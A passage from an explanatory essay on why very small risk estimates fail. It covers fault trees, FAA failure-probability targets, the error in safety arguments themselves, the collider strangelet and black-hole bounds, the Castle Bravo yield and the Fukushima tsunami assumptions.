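# Why confident safety guarantees have failed, and how engineers guard against it

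## What a safety guarantee claims and how very small numbers are reached

A safety guarantee is a claim that a given harm will not happen, or is too unlikely to matter. More than once, experts have put a risk at one in many thousands or millions shortly before the accident happened, as managers of the US Space Shuttle did before the loss of Challenger in 1986. Safety guarantees are routine in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where one accident can kill many people, and a company usually has to persuade a regulator that its system is safe before the system goes into service. Such accidents are too rare for engineers to measure the risk by counting them, so they calculate it from events they can count, such as the failures of pumps, valves and sensors.

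### Basic terms

A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm, such as an aircraft pitching its nose down without a command. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance for makers of large aircraft, defines a failure more narrowly, as any occurrence that leaves a part no longer working as intended, whether the part stops or does the wrong thing. It classes mistakes by pilots, mechanics and designers as errors, which can cause failures but do not count as failures.

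A safety argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence and assumptions to a safety guarantee. A safety case is this argument written down with its evidence, for a stated use in a stated setting. Every safety argument relies on a world model, which is a description of the system and its surroundings. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that an autopilot's world model includes the airframe, the aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors (including how and how often they fail), and the people and other systems that the autopilot interacts with. They stress that safety only makes sense for a system in its setting, because the hazards lie in the setting. That is why the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own.

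Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the usual order of work. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, search for hazards, and write safety requirements to limit them. They check that these requirements address the hazards, then specify, build and verify the system, and finally assemble the safety case. Small probabilities first appear in the safety requirements, as acceptable failure rates. In the safety case, the company claims that the finished system meets these rates.

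### Why the unit matters

A probability such as "one in a million" is incomplete unless it specifies "per flight", "per hour" or "per year". The FAA publishes probabilities that manufacturers may use in their calculations without further justification, and for some events it gives two figures. The probability that an aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed is listed as 2 × 10⁻³ per flight (two in a thousand) and 3 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour (three in ten thousand), an almost sevenfold difference for the same event.

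The fairest unit depends on when the danger arises. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because, it argues, time of exposure relates best to people's lives. But a rate per hour can understate a risk that arises at only one moment of the flight. Suppose a failure matters only at touchdown and has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that becomes 10⁻⁹ per hour, although the landing is just as dangerous. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to calculate the probability of such a failure per flight and divide it by one hour, however long the flight lasts.

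The unit also doesn't show how many systems are running. Nuclear engineers count in reactor-years, one reactor operating for one year. An accident with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would happen about once in 10,000 years at a single reactor, but about once every 25 years across 400 reactors.

### A small fault tree

The standard tool for reaching very small numbers is the fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) updated it. The analyst starts with the accident, known as the top event, and works backwards, asking at each step which events would be necessary and sufficient to cause it. Even without figures, the finished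 tree shows how the accident could happen. If the analyst has figures for the smallest events, the analyst can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the top event.

Consider an invented plant that loses its cooling only if the main pump fails, the backup pump fails to start and the operator misses the alarm. These three events meet at what engineers call an AND gate, because all of them must happen. The main pump fails with a frequency of 10⁻² a year, or once a century. The backup fails to start on one attempt in a thousand (10⁻³), and the operator misses one alarm in a hundred (10⁻²). The calculation is then

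10⁻² per year × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per year.

The pump figure is a frequency and the other two are probabilities that apply each time the need arises, so the result is also a frequency, one loss of cooling in ten million years.

No one has observed that number, but people can observe the inputs to it. A hundred main pumps running for ten years would produce about ten failures, ten thousand test starts of the backup would produce about ten more, and a thousand drills would show about ten missed alarms. Seeing ten losses of cooling would take about a hundred million plant-years. There can be data for "one in a thousand", but "one in ten million" can be reached only by multiplication. Drawing one more box on paper, for a safeguard with a failure probability of 10⁻², would lower the figure to 10⁻⁹.

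Real trees contain many routes to the top event. Engineers call a set of events that is just enough to cause the accident a minimal cut set. The cooling tree has one, and a worked example by the FAA has seven. An OR gate joins alternative routes when any one of them is enough, and the analyst adds their probabilities (a close approximation when all of them are small).

### What the multiplication assumes

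The figure of 10⁻⁷ is correct only if five things are true of the plant.

1. Every route to the accident is in the tree. Suppose that a coolant pipe can also burst, with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, and the analyst left it out. The real figure is then about a hundred times the calculated one, and better pumps would hardly change it. No tree is complete in this sense: as the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* concedes, the analyst includes only the faults that he or she considers realistic. Bloomfield and Rushby report that in modern aircraft no accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the earlier step, at which engineers should have made sure that the requirements covered the hazards.

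2. The failures are independent. Multiplying 10⁻³ by 10⁻² is right only if a dead backup pump makes a missed alarm no more likely. If one power supply feeds both the pump and the alarm, and its loss accounts for every failed start, then the operator will miss the alarm each time the backup fails, and the result is 10⁻⁵ a year instead of 10⁻⁷. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and asks for separate studies of it. Any set of failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent, for instance because of a common cause, counts as a single failure.

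3. The rates of the components are right. Errors in them multiply too: if each of the three inputs is too low by a factor of three, the product is too low by a factor of 27. The FAA accepts that data on component failures are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates, and therefore writes its limits as "on the order of" a value. The operator's 10⁻² is the softest input of all. In aviation it would not appear, because the FAA does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible. Specialists judge whether the crew will recognise the warning and can act on it without excessive workload. If so, the analysis treats the action as done; if not, the designers have to change the task or the system.

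4. People build and run the system as described. A standby part can fail silently and stay failed until somebody checks it, so the probability that it is dead when needed is roughly its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks. In the FAA's worked example, a hidden failure with a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and 1,000 hours between checks has a probability of 4 × 10⁻³. Should mechanics let the interval slip to 3,000 hours, that probability triples, and so does every product that contains it, while the calculation on file stays as it was.

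5. No one is trying to make it fail. A saboteur does not wait for three unlikely events to coincide; he switches off the pumps and the alarm on the same night. The FAA's definition of the external events that manufacturers must consider covers gusts, icing, lightning and bird strikes, and expressly leaves out sabotage and other intentional acts.

Regulators know this. The FAA wants manufacturers to state and justify their assumptions. Where manufacturers cannot validate an important one, it wants them to build extra caution into the analysis or the design, or to show that the conclusion holds without that assumption. This works only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. If a route is missing from the tree, the document has no line where an engineer could justify its absence.

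### Numerical targets

Aviation has the best-known target. The law behind it puts that target in words, without a figure per flight hour. Under FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the current rule for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. "Extremely improbable" means that no one anticipates the event during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. The figures stand in the FAA's guidance, which does not have the force of law:

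| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Legal or customary term | Upper limit per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

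A rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is one event in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The figure comes from rough estimates that British officials made in the 1960s while preparing to certify Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allotted each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply the same figure to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas.

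The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, for a total of 75 million hours. A single condition exactly at the limit would cause an average of 0.075 accidents over that time, so none would be expected. A hundred conditions at the limit would cause seven or eight. The FAA says that its values are not goals or expectations for accident rates.

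The FAA does not rely on the calculated probability alone, either. With narrow exceptions, the ban on single failures applies however improbable they are calculated to be. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the hidden one may not have a probability above 1 in 1,000. In the FAA's worked example, a hidden failure with a probability of 4 × 10⁻³ combines with another of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. Their product is 10⁻⁹, but the design still breaks the rule because the hidden failure is too likely. The agency defends its old figures by arguing that service experience has shown that fail-safe design, judgement and calculation together give acceptable safety. That is a good argument for the practice as a whole, but a much weaker one for the accuracy of any particular estimate of 10⁻⁹.

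Other industries set safety targets differently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that what counts as tolerable is a social and political question. People seem to accept deaths on the road more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains.

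### "Impossible", "very improbable" and "no evidence of danger"

In public statements these claims often stand in for one another, though each needs different support.

Calling a failure "impossible" is a claim about mechanisms. Someone who says that the invented plant cannot lose its cooling would have to show, for example, that the heat escapes without any pump. The FAA leaves limited room for such claims by letting a manufacturer set aside a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it "simply would not occur". Manufacturers may not use probabilistic methods to reach that judgement, so a calculated probability, however small, is not enough to classify a failure as impossible.

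"No evidence of danger" describes what people have found, so it is true of every system that nobody has examined. Even a long record without incidents can be weak evidence of safety. If the plant's real chance of losing its cooling were 1 in 100 a year, it would still have a 60% chance of running for fifty years without an incident. Evidence that a failure does happen is much stronger. The FAA does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient when relevant experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can occur.

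"Very improbable" is a claim about frequency, and it holds only within a world model. If the plant with the figure of 10⁻⁷ lost its cooling in its third year, the engineers could consistently call it bad luck, but a false assumption would be a much better explanation. The figure also doesn't establish how much anyone should trust it, which Bloomfield and Rushby treat as a separate judgement. For example, an engineer might put a system's failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour and be 95% confident in that assessment, which means expecting one such claim in twenty to be wrong.

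## The chance that the safety argument itself is wrong

If one in twenty claims of "below 10⁻⁹ per hour" is wrong, the average risk depends mostly on the true failure rate of the system whose claim is wrong. Suppose that rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The average over all twenty systems is then about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and more than four-fifths of it comes from that one system.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) built a general argument on this point in *Probing the Improbable*. When an expert reports a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, that figure is conditional on the expert's reasoning being sound. Whoever decides whether to go ahead needs the overall chance, which includes the cases where the reasoning is flawed.

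### Correcting the reported number

Let X stand for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is unsound". The report gives P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The decision needs P(X), and probability theory connects them:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

In Ord and colleagues' example, the reported chance of catastrophe is 10⁻⁹. The argument looks very solid, so they give it only a 10⁻³ chance of being flawed. They also put the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at 10⁻³. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under 10⁻⁹ to the overall chance, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had a flaw.

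With the same 10⁻⁶ from flawed reasoning, other reported figures change as follows:

| Reported probability | Corrected probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 | negligible |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million | doubles |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million | 1,000 times higher |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a million | a million times higher |

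The product P(X|¬A) P(¬A) is therefore a floor on the overall chance of catastrophe. Lowering the reported figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion reduces the overall chance by about a tenth of one per cent. Calling the catastrophe impossible sets P(X|A) to zero but leaves the floor unchanged. Whether the floor matters depends on the stakes. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths, but the same extra chance of a house fire wouldn't justify a study.

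Ord and colleagues argue that errors that overstate a risk don't cancel out errors that understate it when the estimate is one in a billion, because nearly any other value is higher. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, has a more useful explanation. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model has a bug, readers are back at what they would have believed without it, perhaps 50%, so any doubt about the model pulls the estimate towards 50%. On this view, P(X|¬A) is roughly the probability one would have given X before hearing the argument, and an argument that one trusts at 99% can lower that probability by a factor of a hundred at most.

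### Theory, model and calculation

To get a grip on P(A), Ord and colleagues separate an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's mechanics or general relativity. The model contains the positions, speeds and masses of particular bodies, along with choices such as whether to include the other planets. The calculation turns the model into a probability. Writing T for an adequate theory, M for an adequate model and C for correct calculations,

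P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

"Adequate" here means accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is wrong in detail but good enough for many purposes.

Lord Kelvin estimated from the planet's heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay supplies additional heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics but left a reaction out of their model. A Mars probe was lost in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Risk analysts often guard against uncertainty by choosing pessimistic values for their inputs, but Kelvin could not have discovered radioactivity by changing his values for heat conduction.

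Nobody has reliable statistics on errors in risk reports, so Ord and colleagues borrow rates from other fields:

- In the biomedical database MEDLINE, the raw retraction rate was about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- Hospital staff got the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of drug administrations.
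- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

From these, they conclude that many arguments have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the chance of a slip in one simple calculation.

The formula needs the rate at which reviewed risk reports contain a mistake big enough to overturn their conclusions, and none of these figures measures that. The 11% consists largely of rounding and copying errors, which can leave a conclusion intact. A nurse may calculate a dose once and in a hurry, while a team can check a safety report for months, though the report also contains many more calculations. Retractions miss unnoticed flaws but include some cases of misconduct. Still, the figures support the claim that careful professionals make mistakes far more often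 than once in a billion attempts. Risk analysts would have to be about a million times more reliable than scientists who publish papers for a reported 10⁻⁹ to be taken at face value.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and then the flaw does no harm. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on gwern.net, collects cases from mathematics. It cites a remark attributed to Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that most of the new results were true although perhaps half the proofs were wrong. When a publisher prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, a younger mathematician spent three years correcting the mistakes, and only one paper could not be fixed. The essay describes its evidence as anecdotal, and contrasts mathematics with psychology and sociology, where wrong methods usually lead to wrong results. A safety argument is like the mathematical cases only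 if there are good reasons, apart from the argument, to believe that the system is safe.

### The strangelet bound

Ord and colleagues tried their method on particle colliders. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this could not happen, but they also wanted evidence that relied less on theory.

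They looked for it in cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in nature. The laboratory's own review, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, drew on the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years and the Moon is still there. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in that argument. A strangelet made on the Moon would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up in the next collision, while one made in a head-on collision at RHIC might be almost at rest and survive. They therefore built a different argument:

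1. Two cosmic rays sometimes meet nearly head-on in space, so any strangelet they made could be slow enough to survive.
2. Over about ten billion years such strangelets would collect in the gas from which stars form.
3. A strangelet inside a star would convert it and release enough energy to look like a supernova.
4. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half.
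5. The chance of a dangerous strangelet is therefore below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk from RHIC is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the full derivation. If each step has only a 10⁻⁴ chance of an error, the derivation has a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is over a million times the bound itself. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had already argued that to claim a risk is below some number, one needs at least that much confidence in every hypothesis behind the claim. In one of his examples of how the hypotheses could fail, strangelets last longer than a microsecond but less than a million years. Those made at RHIC could then still destroy the Earth, while nearly all of those made in space would decay long before they could have any visible effect.

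The bound also depends heavily on assumptions about nuclei. For the lead collisions then planned at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, Dar and colleagues found a safety margin about 50,000 times smaller, which would put the limit near 1 in 10,000 a year. Assuming that iron nuclei make strangelets as readily as lead would make the margin about a hundred billion times larger.

Even when the risk bound was read correctly, people drew unjustified conclusions from it. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this doesn't follow, because a risk equal to the bound would give a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that period. He added that a bound is not an estimate, and that the true risk could well be zero. The first version of the Brookhaven review had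 said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 over RHIC's ten-year life left a comfortable margin of error. After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew such descriptions and rested their case on the theoretical arguments, but in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original version.

Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. If so, a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. When RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a further flaw in the safety argument in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*. The Earth's survival is poor evidence against such disasters, because however common they were, any observer would be on a planet that had escaped. The supernova bound largely avoids this problem, since astronomers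 would see distant stars exploding, but nobody could see the decay of empty space approaching, because it would arrive as fast as its light.

Tegmark and Bostrom replaced the faulty inference with one based on the Earth's age. They argued that if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, they derived a limit of one disaster per billion years. They then assumed that natural collisions were at least a thousand times more likely than colliders to set off a disaster, and so put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

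Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, found a mistake in the replacement argument. A strangelet or a black hole can destroy only a planet that already exists, so a planet's chance of surviving a given time does not depend on when it formed. We therefore cannot infer how common these disasters are from the date the Earth formed. Kent added that on cautious assumptions the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the Earth's formation date only to limit the estimated risk from the decay of empty space. That inference holds because such decay could wipe out a region before any planets formed there. The paper still includes the factor of a thousand and the 10⁻¹² that depends on it.

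Critics found serious faults in the numerical bounds within six years, which suggests that P(¬A), the chance that the argument is wrong, is well above one in a thousand for arguments of this type. None of the faults weakened the theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist, so the published reasoning was weaker than the conclusion, as in much of mathematics.

### Three arguments about black holes

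The main worry about the LHC was that it might produce microscopic black holes, which some theories with extra dimensions of space allow. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) answers this worry with three arguments, each written for the case in which the previous one fails.

1. The black holes would evaporate almost at once. Physicists have derived this effect, known as Hawking radiation, by several routes, and a general principle of quantum mechanics also implies that such heavy objects should quickly decay into lighter ones.
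2. Suppose they did not evaporate. Most would start out with an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would come to rest inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived. They could escape only by losing their charge, and the process that would remove it depends on the same quantum principles as evaporation.
3. Suppose they neither evaporated nor kept their charge. Those made by cosmic rays could then fly straight through the Earth, while slow ones from the LHC might stay. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a trapped black hole could grow. In some scenarios it would need longer than the Sun has left. In all the others, cosmic rays would have planted similar black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, and would have destroyed stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old.

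The third argument has some margin for error. Growth inside the Earth is too slow if the extra dimensions affect gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, and the evidence from dense stars excludes anything above about 1.5 nanometres. These ranges overlap by more than a factor of ten, so a moderate error in either calculation would not leave a gap between them.

Ord and colleagues consider this structure a good way to reduce the chance of argument failure. If each of three arguments had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail one time in a million. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake common to all three would raise the chance that they all fail to about 1 in 1,000. Similarly, the failure of a shared power supply can disable both a backup pump and its alarm.

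Giddings and Mangano chose their arguments well, because an error in one need not undermine the others. If the quantum principles behind evaporation are wrong, black holes should also keep their charge, which would strengthen the argument about charge. The growth calculation relies on well-tested physics at larger distances. But the arguments about charge and dense stars both depend on correct assumptions about cosmic rays, and the same two people wrote the whole analysis. Ord and colleagues recommend that other groups repeat the calculations and that a "red" team try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue" team assesses it. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) later redid the black-hole analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, using an improved method to estimate how many black holes the Earth would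 capture.

### Objections

P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, is nearly unknowable. Ord and colleagues admit this, and it weakens their verdict on the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, an event that kills 6.5 billion people may have a probability of at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument has only a 10⁻⁴ chance of being flawed, P(X|¬A) must be below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume this without further argument, and they conclude that the LHC's safety report should not be the final word.

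That seems too demanding. A flaw in the report would not alone cause a disaster. Black holes would still have to form, remain trapped in the Earth (Giddings and Mangano calculate that they would typically escape) and grow quickly. Three independent conditions with one chance in ten each would already bring the figure down to 0.1%. The formula shows that a reported 10⁻⁹ cannot be taken at face value, but it doesn't provide a replacement.

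One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. That reply doesn't cover colliders, where somebody has proposed a mechanism. From British limits on the risk from nuclear waste, Kent infers that a consistent policy would keep the risk of destroying the Earth well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If P(¬A) is 10⁻⁴, meeting that limit requires P(X|¬A) to be below 10⁻¹¹, and it is hard to imagine an argument that could establish that. Kent thinks further research could lower the bounds a great deal, and that people should revise the policy if it proves unworkable. A better answer to the objection is that the formula forbids nothing until someone adds a limit on acceptable risk. A laboratory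 can argue that the benefits justify a small risk, though Kent notes that Brookhaven's defenders argued instead that the risk was negligible.

**Lotteries show that tiny probabilities can be right.** Ord and colleagues agree, and Alexander explains why. Suppose someone gives Bob a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion players. They may be wrong about how the lottery works, and it may even be rigged, but there is no reason to think it is rigged in Bob's favour, so his chance is still about one in a billion if the argument fails. A fault tree lacks this protection because its small result comes from multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities. If those failures turn out to be linked, the result can rise a thousandfold.

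The essay *Advancing Certainty* defends extreme confidence and criticizes a popular test for it, which is to imagine making a million equally confident statements and being wrong only once. It argues that anyone would make mistakes from exhaustion during months of non-stop talking. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't weaken the case against the collider bounds, because the faults there were in finished work that experts had reviewed.

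**This argument could itself be wrong.** Ord and colleagues accept this. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported 10⁻⁹ should stand, and a 10% chance that 10⁻⁶ is right. The overall probability is then about 10⁻⁷, still a hundred times the reported figure. This answers the objection, because nearly all of the total comes from the 10% chance of the larger risk. Their paper also illustrates the problem. They present Tegmark and Bostrom's 10⁻¹² as the corrected figure for colliders and warn that the correction could itself be flawed, but don't mention that Kent had disputed that figure three years earlier.

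## Models that left out what caused the accident

Critics found the faults in the collider arguments on paper, and no accident has tested those arguments. The forecast for an American hydrogen bomb in 1954, the flood protection of a Japanese nuclear plant in 2011 and the safety analysis of a Canadian radiotherapy machine in the 1980s all failed in practice. In each case, something that the people in charge had left out of their model caused the harm.

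### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons (the energy of 6 million tons of TNT) and thought anything from 4 to 8 was possible. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the forecast at 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts it at 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, almost twice the 8 megatons that the designers had thought possible.

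The error concerned the fuel. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is scarce and decays within years, so the designers had the bomb make its own from lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron strikes a lithium-6 nucleus, the nucleus splits into tritium and helium, and the tritium can then fuse with the deuterium around it. Each such fusion releases a fast neutron, which may strike more lithium or split an atom in the uranium casing.

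Only 37–40% of the lithium in the device was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, the commoner form, which the designers treated as nearly inert. That is a fair description of how it behaves with slow neutrons. But a neutron with more than about 2.8 million electronvolts of energy can break a lithium-7 nucleus apart:

neutron + lithium-7 → tritium + helium-4 + neutron

The neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion carry about 14 million electronvolts, five times the energy needed to break up lithium-7. Ord and colleagues loosely describe this process as decay, but lithium-7 is stable and breaks up only when a neutron hits it. The reaction produced tritium that the designers had not counted on, along with a neutron that could make more tritium from lithium-6. By Nuclear Weapon Archive's figures, about 10 of the 15 megatons came from fast neutrons splitting uranium atoms, so the extra fusion did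 much of its damage indirectly, by supplying more of those neutrons.

Anyone who knew the fuel's composition could have seen how much depended on this assumption, because it excluded 60% of the lithium as a source of tritium. If all the lithium had produced tritium as readily as lithium-6 does, the supply would have been about two and a half times what the designers allowed for. The yield was also two and a half times their best guess, though the match is partly luck because yield does not rise in proportion to tritium. Physicists could already make 14-million-electronvolt neutrons in the laboratory, so they could have measured the reaction before the test.

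Sonicbomb, a hobbyist website and not a strong source, reports that J. Carson Mark, the head of theoretical design at Los Alamos, speculated that Bravo could "go big". He thought it might exceed the predicted yield by 20%. That would have been about 7.2 megatons, still within the designers' range.

Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing trawler. The military task force had to evacuate three atolls. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) counts about 665 islanders who received excessive doses and describes Bravo as the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians. The unexpected yield does not explain all of that harm, and the history gives much more space to the winds and the fallout forecasts than to it.

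### A calculation that held

Twelve years earlier, in 1942, physicists working towards the first atomic bomb met in Berkeley. Edward Teller suggested there that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others soon concluded that it would not. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), Los Alamos report LA-602. They issued it a year after the first bomb test, so the people who approved that test must have relied on earlier versions of the work.

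A reaction of this kind can spread only if the hot region produces energy faster than it loses it. In extremely hot air, electrons lose energy as X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. The three physicists compared this loss with the energy that fusing nitrogen could supply at each temperature. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse under such conditions, so they assumed a rate close to the largest that the size of the nuclei allows. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. They also identified a further loss, from electrons passing energy directly to light, and treated it as an extra safety margin.

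A reader who could not check the physics could still have found a clue beforehand that this calculation would hold and the Bravo forecast would not, by asking which way an error in each unmeasured number would push the result. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set their unknown reaction rate at its upper limit, so a mistake about it would almost certainly have meant that the air was even harder to ignite than they had calculated. Bravo's designers set theirs near zero, so a mistake could only mean a bigger explosion. The physicists' credentials would not have helped, because leading scientists at the same laboratory produced both predictions.

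Bravo's designers were right to give a best guess when predicting the yield. That guess became a safety assumption once the task force had to plan for the fallout.

Asking whether errors make a result too high or too low works only for quantities in the calculation. It would not have revealed a different way for the air to burn. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged that a less simple mode of burning might exist, and that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They called for further work. There were good reasons to trust their conclusion more than the Bravo forecast, but no good reason to put the odds that it was right at a billion to one.

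The Bravo test later checked part of the argument by accident. The bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and the atmosphere still did not ignite. The designers' mistake did not undermine the ignition argument, because the argument covered every temperature and did not depend on an accurate forecast of the yield.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the plant's designers based its flood protection on historical records. They set the maximum flood level at 3.1 metres above sea level, the height that the tsunami from the 1960 Chilean earthquake had reached at Onahama, a port in the same prefecture. The Japan Trench, where one tectonic plate slides under another,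 lies off the coast. The designers had no record of earthquakes in the part of the trench opposite the plant, and they took this absence as support for the 3.1-metre level.

The absence of records was weak evidence, because tsunamis of this kind can be centuries apart. Common international practice at the time was to take the largest earthquake on record, increase its size and assume that it would happen at the closest possible point. The designers did not add that margin for the first two reactors. Earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had struck similar geological settings in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, but Japanese seismologists did not agree that one could happen off Japan's coast.

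TEPCO did reassess the danger, although no Japanese regulation required it to, using a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published in 2002. The method included a standard list of earthquake sources, again drawn from historical data, and assumed that no earthquake along the trench opposite the plant would cause a tsunami. In 2009 TEPCO repeated the calculation with the latest data on the seabed and the tides, and got a maximum of 6.1 metres. It then raised the motors of the pumps that remove heat from the reactors after shutdown, but did nothing to keep water away from the emergency diesel generators.

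By then TEPCO also had a very different estimate. In 2002 a Japanese government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, had proposed a model that did allow for earthquakes in that part of the trench. Between 2007 and 2009 TEPCO applied the model to a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima and calculated that the wave would run up to about 15 metres at the plant and flood the main buildings.

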